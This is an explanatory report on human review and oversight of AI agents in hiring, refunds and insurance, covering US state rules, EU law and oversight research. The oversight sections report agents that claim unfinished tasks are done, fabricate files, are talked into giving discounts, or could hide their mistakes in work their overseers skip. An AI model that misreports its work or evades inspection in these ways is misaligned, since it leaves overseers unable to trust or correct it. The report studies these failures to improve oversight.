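The draft also required an independent reviewer "whenever feasible", defined as someone who neither made the original decision nor was a subordinate of the person who did. This works well when a manager has rejected someone on a system's advice. But when an agent has decided alone, there is no human decision-maker for the reviewer to be independent of, so the wording would arguably allow the recruiter who wrote the agent's instructions to hear the appeal.

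The employment law firm Fisher Phillips observed in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that the August rules went well beyond the statute. Crenshaw said much the same of the October version, arguing that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override. However, the statute also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output. Staney reports that the adopted rules keep the ban on AI assistance. They also require deployers to confirm a request for review within 10 days and finish the review within 45.

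The ban may still allow a recruiter to read a machine-written summary of the application. In the August draft, the ban covered ADMT, and the Act's definition of ADMT excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. A summary that omitted the freelance work would repeat the original mistake.

#### How deep the review must go

Under the August draft, the reviewer first had to work out what kind of review could change the outcome. In one example, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because its system counted rental violations that investigators had already cleared. Running the system again would not help because it has no record that the violations were cleared, so a person has to weigh the tenant's evidence. In another, a shop's software rejects a customer's application for a store card. The reviewer confirms that the software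 worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, then ends the review without examining the underlying evidence.

The second example makes sense for a fixed threshold because the reviewer has nothing to weigh. It would be a poor guide to reviewing a score of 38 from a language model. "Functioned as expected" could describe almost any score such a model produces, so the review might establish only that the software had run. The Act's requirement to consider primary evidence should prevent that reading, but a reluctant employer could cite the example to support it.

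If the system did malfunction, the draft allowed the deployer to correct it and repeat the decision. But an agent that uses a language model may score the same application differently on a second run even if nobody has fixed anything, so a better result doesn't prove that the fault is gone.

#### When a review is commercially reasonable

The Act grants review only "to the extent commercially reasonable" and doesn't define the phrase. The August draft listed factors to weigh together:

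- the type of review needed
- the size of the harm and whether it is reversible
- how much the available evidence would add
- the deployer's size and capacity
- the cost and technical feasibility of the review
- the availability of qualified reviewers

The draft required the deployer to prove with specific evidence that a review was not reasonable. It presumed that a review was reasonable for a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, and its examples applied this presumption to housing. A lost job interview probably would not qualify, because one interview is rarely somebody's only route to an income.

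These factors are hard to apply to automation at scale. A company that rejects thousands of applicants but employs only two recruiters has few qualified reviewers because it bought an agent to do their work. If regulators accepted that shortage as a reason to refuse human review, a deployer could weaken the right to review by cutting staff. The burden of proof helps prevent this, as does the factor for size and capacity, which a large employer would struggle to use in its favour.

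#### Whether the review comes in time

The recruiter in the running example wants ten interviews booked by Friday, but the employer has 30 days to tell a rejected applicant about the decision and another 45 to complete a review. A compliant process can therefore take 75 days, plus the time the applicant takes to request the review, and by then the job has probably been filled. The August draft required deployers to suspend an adverse outcome during the review "where possible". A landlord who plans to end a lease in the spring can easily do this, but an employer would have to hold the vacancy open.

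### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the Act. A violation is a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection law, which allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, if the problem seems fixable, the attorney general must first send the company a notice of violation and give it 60 days to fix the problem. Companies that violate the Act knowingly or repeatedly can lose this grace period. The Act gives rejected applicants no new right to sue, but they can still bring a discrimination claim under other laws.

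Enforcement is likely to be limited at first. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the Act in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. In a letter accompanying the October draft, the department said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw replied that such a statement doesn't bind anyone and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties.

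Other business groups made similar requests at the public hearing on 26 October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay urged the department to strengthen the rules. The start date stayed at 1 January 2027.

A lawsuit may delay enforcement further. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued in April 2026 over the 2024 law. Staney adds that a court order bars enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules, and the order was still in place on 3 December. The legislature has since repealed the 2024 law and replaced it with a narrower Act, so it is unclear how much of xAI's original challenge carries over. The order restrains the attorney general but doesn't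 change the date from which the new Act applies to decisions.

### Opt-outs and appeals in California

California's rules on ADMT are regulations under its general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act. Their requirements start on the same day as Colorado's but apply only to businesses that the Act covers, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Many smaller employers are therefore exempt.

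California's definition of ADMT is narrower too. A technology qualifies only if it replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. For a person's part to count as human involvement, that person must:

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information
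- have the authority to make or change the decision

California's regulations do not cover a system if a recruiter reads the scores and the applications and can overrule the agent. Colorado law considers much the same facts, but it presumes the score mattered once the recruiter has seen it. California has no such presumption and makes human involvement part of its definition of a covered system. Neither state sets a minimum review time per application.

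Businesses that use automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for significant decisions must generally let people opt out of it, unless they let people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. A business that offers an opt-out needs a separate human process for everyone who asks, including people the software would have accepted, while one that offers an appeal has to review only the cases of people who appeal a decision against them. Businesses that make a high volume of decisions will therefore usually prefer to offer an appeal.

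Under a separate exception for hiring, an employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it uses the system solely to assess how well applicants could do the job, and if the system works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The employer can use this exception without offering an appeal. A Californian rejected by the hypothetical agent may therefore have neither an opt-out nor an appeal, while an applicant in Colorado could at least ask for a review.

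### States that require a human decision first

Several states have stricter rules for health insurance. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent health professional must make that decision after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making such denials, even in part. Since July 2026, an Arizona insurer's medical director must personally review each denial based on medical necessity and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

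Under this rule, only refusals need prior approval. An insurer's agent can approve a knee operation on its own, but a clinician has to step in when the agent might refuse one. The clinician's workload depends on how often that happens. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, found that private Medicare plans refused about 6% of requests for advance approval in 2023. At that rate, a clinician would review roughly one request in sixteen. The same rule would save a recruiter almost no work, because the hiring agent rejects 390 of its 400 applicants.

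A required signature doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the file. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer system to help refuse more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed how the report portrayed the system, which it said was meant to speed up payment. The episode predates these laws and involved an ordinary matching program rather than an AI agent. It suggests why Arizona's law refers to independent medical judgment as well as to a medical director, although a regulator would still need records of time spent to tell whether the director had exercised that judgment.

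Outside health insurance, governors have vetoed some of the more demanding proposals. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. It would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers, and required a human reviewer to examine other information when they relied mainly on one. In March 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill that resembled Colorado's 2024 law and would have let people appeal adverse decisions.

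Connecticut has enacted a lighter version for employment. *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026) explains that after an adverse decision, the employer must state the principal reasons, how much the automated output contributed to the decision, and what type of data the system processed and where it came from. The person can also examine and correct data that others supplied. This would help an applicant whose file contains another person's criminal record more than one whose file is accurate but whose score makes no sense.

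### Which of an agent's steps a person can have reviewed

Colorado's lawmakers defined a consequential decision as a "decision, determination, or action" about a consumer, which is broad enough to cover software that acts on its own. They excluded routine processes that don't materially influence the outcome, such as scheduling, triaging customer service requests, communicating decisions and managing workflows. A hiring agent performs several of these tasks in sequence.

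| Step | Likely treatment under SB 26-189 |
|---|---|
| The agent opens 400 applications | Data processing, which is not a decision |
| It saves a score for each applicant | An output that influences the decision |
| It leaves 390 people off the interview list | The consequential decision |
| It books ten interviews | Routine scheduling, which the Act excludes |
| It sends 390 rejections | Communication of a decision, which the Act excludes |

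The decision to reject an applicant may be the hardest step to find in the records. The agent sorts the scores inside the model and then starts writing emails, so the log can show 400 scores and 390 rejections with nothing in between. If an applicant requests a review of the decision, the recruiter has to reconstruct it from the scores and emails. For an employer that wants to prevent mistakes, the important step is the email, because holding it back is the last chance to keep a bad decision from taking effect.

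The exclusions depend on what a step does, not on what the employer calls it. If a scheduling agent offers interview times and drops any applicant who doesn't reply within an hour, it has selected people for employment, and the exclusion for scheduling should no longer apply. A triage agent raises the same issue if it sends a benefits claimant's message to a queue that nobody reads until the deadline has passed, though the claimant might have trouble showing that any person or system made a decision.

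The same logic should cover errors earlier in the chain, such as a misread application. A recruiter who goes back to the application, as the Act requires, can catch the mistake. Errors are harder to catch when the agent gathers its own evidence. If an agent searches the web for a candidate's past work and misses the best of it, the file still looks complete, and the reviewer does not have to consider anything beyond the "available" evidence.

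#### General-purpose agents

The Act also excludes technology that communicates with consumers in ordinary language to inform them, answer questions or make recommendations. The exclusion applies only if nobody has marketed, configured or intended the technology for consequential decisions, and an acceptable use policy prohibits such use. An AI office assistant that answers questions about parental leave would qualify, but it would lose the exclusion if an HR department configured it to screen job applicants.

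That HR department would become a deployer but probably not a developer, because the Act exempts organisations that develop a system only for their own use. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the same change of purpose can make the employer responsible for the provider's duties. A reviewer in Colorado must understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its output, but the Colorado Act requires developers to supply documentation only for systems marketed, configured or sold for consequential decisions. If the original vendor neither intended nor supported such use, no other company has to give the recruiter this information, so the HR department has to work it out by testing the agent.

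Responsibility is also unclear when another company runs the agent. In its August notice, the Department of Law asked who should have the deployer's duties if a staffing agency operates the ADMT and an employer relies on the result. The applicant may have dealt only with the agency, but the employer is the one that can still offer an interview.

### What appeals catch and what they miss

Reviewing only the decisions that people appeal takes far less work than reviewing every decision. Suppose a large employer's agents reject 4,800 applicants overnight, 3% of them appeal, and each review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing the 144 appeals would take 48 hours, while reviewing all 4,800 rejections would take 1,600 hours.

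| | Cases | Reviewer time |
|---|---|---|
| Review only the appeals | 144 | 48 hours |
| Review every rejection | 4,800 | 1,600 hours |

One recruiter could handle the appeals within Colorado's 45-day limit by spending about an hour and a half on them each working day. Reviewing every rejection in the same period would take more than six people working full time. If the agents rejected as many people every working night, the appeals alone would take six full-time reviewers, and reviewing every rejection would take 200.

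The 3% appeal rate is an assumption, and it has a large effect on the result. In the private Medicare plans that KFF studied, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of refusals in 2023. At that rate, the employer would face 576 appeals and 192 hours of work. A rate below 12% seems plausible because job applicants have less at stake than patients and usually have nobody to appeal for them, as doctors do for patients. However, a disclosure with a clear link to a review form could raise the rate.

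The savings arise because most rejected applicants never appeal. Suppose that 5% of the 4,800 rejections, or 240, are mistakes. If wrongly rejected applicants appeal at the same 3% rate as everyone else, about seven of them will have their cases reviewed. They may well appeal more often, because some will know that something went wrong. But even if they are five times as likely to appeal, only 36 will do so, and the other 204 will stay rejected however careful the reviewers are.

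People may not appeal a decision even when they think it is wrong. KFF found that the Medicare plans wholly or partly reversed more than 80% of the refusals that patients appealed. The appealed cases were probably stronger than average, but some of the others would very likely have succeeded too, though at a lower rate. Some rejected job applicants won't read the disclosure, and others will have found another job or will worry about annoying an employer they hope to apply to again.

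Appeals are also a misleading measure of the agent's accuracy. In the example with 36 justified appeals, reviewers would overturn a quarter of the 144 cases, five times the true error rate. If nobody appealed, the agent would appear to make no mistakes. Reviewing a random sample of 144 rejections would take the same 48 hours and find about seven errors. This would give a much better estimate of the overall error rate but correct fewer wrong rejections. SB 26-189 does not require an employer to take such a sample or to reopen similar cases after a successful appeal.

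A reviewer who reads only one applicant's file can't see some faults. If the agent scores applicants over 50 five points lower than equally qualified younger ones, each rejected applicant may still receive a plausible reason, such as gaps in recent training. Detecting the pattern requires comparing hundreds of scores, which is closer to what the impact assessments in Colorado's 2024 law were for. Such discrimination remains illegal in Colorado under other statutes, but an applicant needs some reason to suspect it before challenging it.

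The Act excludes advertising and search from consequential decisions, so an agent that chooses who sees a job advertisement can keep people out of the applicant pool without rejecting them. The employer has no record of these people applying, so they receive no notice and have no decision to appeal.

Agents can also do harm without deciding anything about a person. The hiring agent might email the full list of applicants to the wrong company or delete the applicant database. Privacy or contract law may give someone a claim, but neither act is an adverse outcome under SB 26-189, and a reviewer would have no decision to reconsider.

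## The view that a competent overseer can do the job if the system is built for it

A fleet of 50 agents needs 40 reviewers only if somebody has to check every action, and people who think human oversight can work argue that no law requires this. The AI Act requires competent overseers and oversight in proportion to the risk. Nannini and colleagues conclude that, outside biometric identification, the Act makes prior approval depend on the risk assessment. On their reading, an agent can act without a person's approval if the remaining risk is acceptable without it, but a person must be able to step in first if that risk is unacceptable because the action is irreversible or affects fundamental rights. On this view, a deployer needs enough overseers for its agents' risky actions, and a system that lets them understand and stop those actions.

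### Four conditions for an effective overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, who come from computer science, philosophy, law and psychology, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. By their definition, an overseer is effective if and only if the person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

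Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Watching is not enough, and neither are "pseudo-options" such as a broken stop button. For a tool that recommends university applicants, the power to disregard the recommendation may be enough. The overseer of an agent needs more, because an agent acts on its own conclusions. If a hiring agent emails rejections as soon as it has ranked the applicants, a button for correcting scores comes too late for the people it has already rejected. The system therefore has to pause before the emails go out, and the pause has to work whatever the model does. A written instruction is not enough to ensure this. Nannini and colleagues point out that an instruction not to delete files, for example, is only a suggestion that a model may or may not follow.

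Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would do. With an agent, the overseer must know what it has already done and what it will do next if a particular action goes ahead. The agent's own account is not a reliable source. Nannini and colleagues cite tests in which agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. If an agent sends email, for example, the overseer needs to see the mail server's record of what was sent as well as the agent's summary.

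An overseer has self-control if they can decide on a course of action and follow through, which includes keeping their attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles. If the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight is ineffective, however conscientious the person. Scrolling through the log of 50 agents is probably that dull too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, links self-control to giving overseers a stimulating task and some autonomy.

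Finally, the overseer must want to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone affected. This is harder when one person has two duties. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must both invite the best candidates and prevent unfairness. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. The recruiter who wants ten interviews booked by Friday faces a similar conflict. The AI Act barely addresses an overseer's motives, although its fines give organisations a reason to care about them.

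Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much is enough in a given setting. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding out what an overseer lacks than for setting a staffing level. The researchers also hold that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and that a person who lacks any of those three is not.

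### What the overseer's employer has to provide

Most of these conditions depend on the employer as much as on the overseer. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) adopts the four conditions and describes several cases in which an organisation undermined them.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of support. Advisers could formally override the result, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without a proper review. Staff in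 both cases had the formal power to intervene, and a better interface would not have done much to help them use it.

The EDPS also reports an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Participants were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This counts against the view that a competent overseer is enough, because the participants knew the work.

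The EDPS mostly proposes management remedies. Overseers need decent working conditions, enough time for the kind of judgement they make, and the freedom to override the system without fear for their jobs. Their training should include real examples of the system's failures, since research has found that this can reduce automation bias. For serious decisions, two people can judge the case without seeing each other's answers.

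Employers can also plant test cases. Some airport X-ray machines insert fake images of weapons at unpredictable intervals and immediately show screeners whether they caught them. An employer could do the same with an invented job application that the hiring agent is known to misread. This keeps overseers alert when real errors are rare, and it measures how many they miss.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns this advice into specific items. They include a maximum workload for each shift, a record of every override, and authority for overseers to halt the whole system without reprisal. Another item is that overseers should do no other work while overseeing. Many deployers of agents would fail this one because their overseers are often also the agents' users. The checklist is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions and does not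 bind private employers.

The EDPS warns that a system should not be in production if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. Competent overseers therefore do not justify buying an unreliable agent. The approach works best with an agent that is already reliable, but people find reliable agents the hardest to watch closely.

### Holding only the actions that matter

Nannini and colleagues propose a form of selective approval for agents. The agent asks for confirmation before high-impact actions, and its actions can be undone where this is technically feasible. The deployer can adjust the limits on what the agent does alone, since a bank and a florist will accept different risks.

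The design also deals with the queue that forms when agents wait for people. The system tracks which planned steps depend on which others. When it holds an action for approval, it suspends only the steps that need its result, and the agent carries on with the rest. After the person decides, the system checks the suspended steps against current information before carrying them out. Nannini and colleagues include this because a bottleneck gives organisations a reason to cut back on oversight.

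Some proponents of this view consider a rule such as "all financial actions require approval" too coarse, because it treats a small routine payment like a large suspicious one. They propose that the deployer set a limit for each type of decision, and that the system adjust oversight of each action using live data, such as the model's confidence or an unusual pattern of behaviour.

### A refund agent with one overseer

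Suppose an online shop's agent handles 1,000 refund requests a day. Article 26 would not normally apply, since such an agent is rarely high-risk, but it is a good test of the design because the stakes are easy to see. The shop might set these limits:

| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the customer's message, order and delivery record | Runs freely | It changes nothing |
| Email a return label | Runs freely | The label costs little and the shop can cancel it |
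| Refund up to €100 to the original card | Runs freely, but the money leaves at the end of the day | The overseer can cancel it until then |
| Refund more than €100 | Waits for approval | The money is hard to recover |
| Refund any amount to a different card | Waits for approval | This may be fraud |
| Refuse a refund | Waits for approval | The customer may be legally entitled to it |

The last row is easy to forget, because a shop that considers only its own losses will hold payments for review but let refusals go through unchecked.

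Live data can change how a single case is treated. A €40 refund would wait if it was the customer's sixth that month, while a €300 refund might go through if the warehouse had already received and inspected the goods. The shop can also change the limits, for example by lowering the €100 limit to €50 after a wave of fraud.

Suppose a customer writes that a €600 laptop arrived with a cracked screen and asks for a refund to a new card. The agent emails a return label, books a warehouse inspection and tells the customer that a person is checking the refund. The refund isn't paid until that check is done, and the confirmation email and the closing of the case have to wait for the payment. Meanwhile, the agent goes on to other customers.

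The overseer's screen shows the customer's message and photographs, the order, the courier's record, any earlier refunds, and the amount and card that the agent proposes. These come directly from the shop's systems. The agent's recommendation stays hidden until the overseer has entered a decision. Sterz and colleagues and the EDPS both discuss this precaution as a way to stop people from just adopting the machine's answer. The overseer can approve the refund, refuse it, change the amount, send the money to the original card, or pause all refunds. If the approval comes three hours later, the system checks the payment again, because the customer's bank may have reversed the original charge in the meantime and the shop would then be paying twice.

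If 80 of the 1,000 requests wait for approval and each takes four minutes, the overseer needs 5 hours and 20 minutes a day. The shop should also check some of the 920 that didn't wait for approval. The EDPS gives 10% as an example sampling rate, which here means 92 cases and another 6 hours or so. The shop would need about one and a half overseers, compared with more than eight to review every request. Because the shop sends small refunds only at the end of the day, the overseers can still cancel any bad ones they find in the sample.

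The shop could build this version with fixed rules and a payment system that enforces them. The full design will take longer. Nannini and colleagues write that no existing product uses live data to set the level of oversight for each action in the way they think Article 14 requires.

### What has to be true for this to work

Selective approval depends on somebody identifying the risky actions beforehand. There is some evidence that a program can pick out the cases that need a person. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which a program proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the program uses it, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. People restricted to the set decided more accurately on certain tasks. But those tasks had a fixed list of possible answers, and an agent's next action usually doesn't come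 from such a list.

Many small actions can also add up to a large loss. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and lost money over the month. A limit on transaction size would probably have allowed most of those sales. If 30 customers a day discovered a phrase that persuades the refund agent to pay out €90, the shop would lose €2,700 a day and none of the payments would require approval. A 10% sample would include about three of them a day, and an attentive overseer might well connect them. Without the sample, the shop would have to anticipate the pattern.

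The overseer must also be able to understand a held action in time. This is easier with refunds, because the relevant facts fit on one screen and a customer can wait until the afternoon. Mitchell and colleagues argue that with agents in general, even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice, and that long use of automation weakens the skills that oversight requires. They still think better design would help, and recommend deliberate pauses, rotation of overseers, training to recognise fatigue, and practice that maintains people's own skills. Today's products provide almost none of this, they argue, so their criticism is more of current practice than of the view itself.

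Deployers must then be willing to pay for the staff. The refund shop can afford its overseers because only 8% of requests wait for review, and it still saves the work of nearly seven people. An employer that properly reviewed every rejection by its hiring agent would save very little. A bad refund also costs the shop its own money, whereas a mistaken rejection harms the applicant. The employer may never learn of the mistake and has little commercial reason to pay somebody to find it.

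## The view that people cannot oversee agents working at machine speed

The refund shop's overseers have training, time, a good screen and the power to stop a payment. Critics of human oversight doubt that this is enough. They argue that people can't stay attentive to a machine that is nearly always right, and that even attentive people often can't understand what an agent is doing. They also argue that laws requiring an overseer make it easier to justify systems that nobody should use. A deployer could answer one of these arguments and still face the other two.

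### Watching for rare failures

The argument about attention predates AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants and cockpits where machines did the routine work and people stepped in when something went wrong. She found that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour, so the plant needs an automatic alarm. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators who have seen it work for months will not be looking. Making them keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can copy down figures without taking them in.

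When the alarm goes off, the operator needs to know what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. In that time, the fleet of 50 agents described earlier would take 4,500 to 9,000 actions. The operator also needs skills that fade without practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned by running them manually, which later operators would not have. A recruiter who has read applications for ten years can probably tell that a score of 38 is wrong, but someone hired to supervise the agent may never learn to.

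Bainbridge called it impossible for an operator to monitor the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better than the operator. The operator has no good basis for choosing which decisions to accept, and the computer works too fast for anyone to check them in real time. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

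*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend heavily on technology, found that these problems had persisted despite large improvements in speed and reliability. But deployers can often pause an agent, unlike an aircraft. Speed is also mainly a problem for supervising agents as they work, since an agent that needs prior approval has to wait for it.

### Harmless steps in a harmful sequence

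Even an overseer who stays alert all day may see nothing wrong. *SafetyDrift* (2026) defines "safety drift" as a sequence of actions that each pass a safety check in their immediate context but together break a safety rule. For example, an agent may read an internal document and then send an email. Both steps are harmless alone, but if the document contained login details, the agent may have leaked them.

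The hiring agent could cause harm in the same way. To book an interview room, it might need to read an applicant's request for wheelchair access. If it then scores the application, the applicant's disability may affect the score, but a recruiter who approves each step separately has no reason to object.

*PASTABench* (2026), a set of tests for programs that monitor agents, reports that existing checks on single steps miss risks that build up over a sequence, while checks on whole sequences usually give a verdict only after the sequence has ended. Human reviewers face much the same problem. They could avoid it by following the sequence as it unfolds, but Bainbridge thought people could not sustain such continuous watching.

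Overseers often rely on the agent's own account of its work. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated an agent's plan as an accurate record of what it then did. Another said that an agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and very confident. Some developers also took passing tests as proof that code was correct, or trusted the agent because they didn't know the subject well enough to check. Agents' reports can also hide failures. Mitchell and colleagues cite tests in which agents replaced sources they could not reach, or fabricated files. Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants, where automatic controls can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct.

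The interviews also contain evidence against the strongest version of this argument. Developers adjusted their scrutiny to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while others let agents work freely mainly on prototypes. However, these developers were experienced programmers, most of them at the researchers' own company, and they gave their agents fairly small tasks. Overseers with less expertise and longer tasks would probably depend more on what the agent reports.

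### How agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. Users develop approval fatigue, and because they do less of the underlying task themselves, they gradually lose the knowledge they need to recognise a bad plan. More capable agents make this worse because users have fewer occasions to step in.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly use people's approvals and ratings to train and evaluate AI systems. If a tired overseer approves a plan because it reads smoothly, the system may record a success. Training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which give the next overseer less information to check. This can happen without any developer intending it if training rewards approval instead of well-checked work. An agent that could predict what its overseer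 won't inspect might also confine its mistakes to those parts of its work.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. The findings on lost skills come largely from other kinds of automation and AI tools, and developers' complaints about boredom are self-reports. The feedback loop is a plausible hypothesis, since people tend to prefer and trust models that agree with them, but Mitchell and colleagues don't cite a direct test of it on agents.

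Besides the breaks, rotation and training described earlier, Mitchell and colleagues want deployers to measure how well oversight is working. They suggest watching for these signs:

- Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
- Reviews don't get longer as the agent's work becomes more complex.
- The overseer doesn't ask for more information when the stakes rise.

They would also have the agent finish a logical unit of work and present it as a whole, so that the overseer can judge related actions together. Auditors would compare the agent's summaries with the raw logs. The overseer would be someone who gains nothing from approving the output, which would exclude, for example, a recruiter who needs to book ten interviews by Friday.

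Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that some of these measures have drawbacks. Timing reviews is a form of workplace surveillance, and an overseer who knows about it can open a file and let time pass without reviewing it. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting errors for overseers to find, but Bainbridge warned that operators lose trust in a computer if somebody artificially raises its failure rate. Immediately showing overseers that an error was planted, as airport X-ray machines do, should reduce that problem.

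One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user must authorise actions while keeping track of a plan already under way. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The contrast with search engines is persuasive, but the claim about speed is harder to assess. Anthropic found that experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often than beginners, which may be a sign that people adapt to some extent.

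### Green's survey of oversight policies

Ben Green (2021) makes the argument about institutions in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a survey of 41 policies. Green found that, on the available evidence, people cannot perform the functions the policies assign them. As a result, the policies legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing them. An agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and that official may take the blame when something goes wrong.

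In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing offenders, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. The main safeguard was the judge's own discretion, which offers little protection if judges tend to follow the score.

Policymakers still favour keeping a human in the loop. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes this as fast becoming the "default answer" in US policy on government AI, from the White House's national framework to state bills.

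Agents may make inadequate oversight harder to notice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can follow, and warns that this can go unnoticed long before any particular failure. An approval log looks much the same whether or not anyone read the requests. Deployers also have a financial reason not to examine the problem too closely. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that effective oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the main attraction of agents, their ability to work on their own.

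### Proof before use

Green proposes that governments adopt "institutional oversight" rather than simply remove the person and automate the decision. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and support any proposed human oversight with empirical evidence, so it could not justify a bad system by promising that somebody will check it. The public must then be able to review these justifications, and the agency needs democratic approval before it can adopt the system.

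A city government that wants to use the hiring agent could run a trial in which recruiters review 200 of the agent's decisions under realistic deadlines and workloads. Twenty of those decisions would contain known errors. If the recruiters caught only six, the city would know that its safeguard misses 70% of the errors. It would then have to redesign the process or give up the agent.

EU law requires less. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies to carry out an impact assessment, but the assessment doesn't have to show that overseers catch errors. Public bodies must notify the authorities of the results but don't have to wait for approval.

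Green's proposal would need changes to work for agents in general. A private employer has no voters to review the evidence, so a regulator would probably have to judge it. Because agents change often, the deployer would also have to repeat the test after every major update, which is expensive but cheaper than discovering the errors through complaints.

### Escalation instead of constant watching

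Defenders of human oversight can reply that the older findings are about different jobs. Bainbridge's operators watched for rare faults, and much of the research behind Green's conclusion tested people who received an algorithm's advice on each decision. With selective escalation, the overseer receives only cases that need a decision. Nannini and colleagues propose a design in which the overseer can also take time over each case, because the agent continues with any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

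*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, similarly argues that people need not review every action, and that oversight should be judged by its practical effect rather than by the presence of a named reviewer. Bainbridge, too, thought people could be impressive problem solvers when not under time pressure.

This is a good answer to the half-hour limit, but not to all of Bainbridge's argument. An escalation rule is a kind of alarm, and somebody still has to notice when it misses cases. The rule also leaves the overseer with only the difficult cases, and Bainbridge warned that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the rest harder. But she noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms stay in practice, so the refund shop's 80 decisions a day may keep its overseers in better practice than two a week would. Several hundred a day would probably cause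 approval fatigue.

Escalation doesn't solve harmful sequences either, because a rule applied to one action at a time can't flag them. The deployer could hold every email that an agent tries to send after opening a file of passwords, but somebody has to think of that combination first.

### Whether a weak check is better than none

Another reply is that removing the person may remove the only check. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer catches ten of the errors. This is poor oversight, but without it 50 errors would go uncorrected instead of 40.

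That comparison assumes that the employer would use the agent for the same decisions with or without a reviewer, which Green's argument gives reason to doubt. If the employer couldn't point to a reviewer, it might give the agent only half the decisions and leave the rest to its staff, who get 2% wrong. The agent would then make 25 errors and the staff ten, for a total of 35, compared with the 40 that remain with the reviewer. The reviewer would therefore have increased the number of errors by making wider use of the agent seem safe.

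A survey of policies cannot establish how often this happens. It can show what governments require, but not which systems they would have rejected if they could not have cited human oversight as a justification.

### What would refute each argument

| Argument | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| People can't stay attentive and keep their skills | After several months with a reliable agent, overseers catch as many planted errors as they did in the first week |
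| People can't understand what the agent is doing | Overseers with independent records recognise harmful sequences before the last step, without stopping many harmless ones |
| Training on approvals makes agents harder to oversee | Agents trained on tired overseers' approvals are as easy to check as agents trained on alert overseers' approvals |
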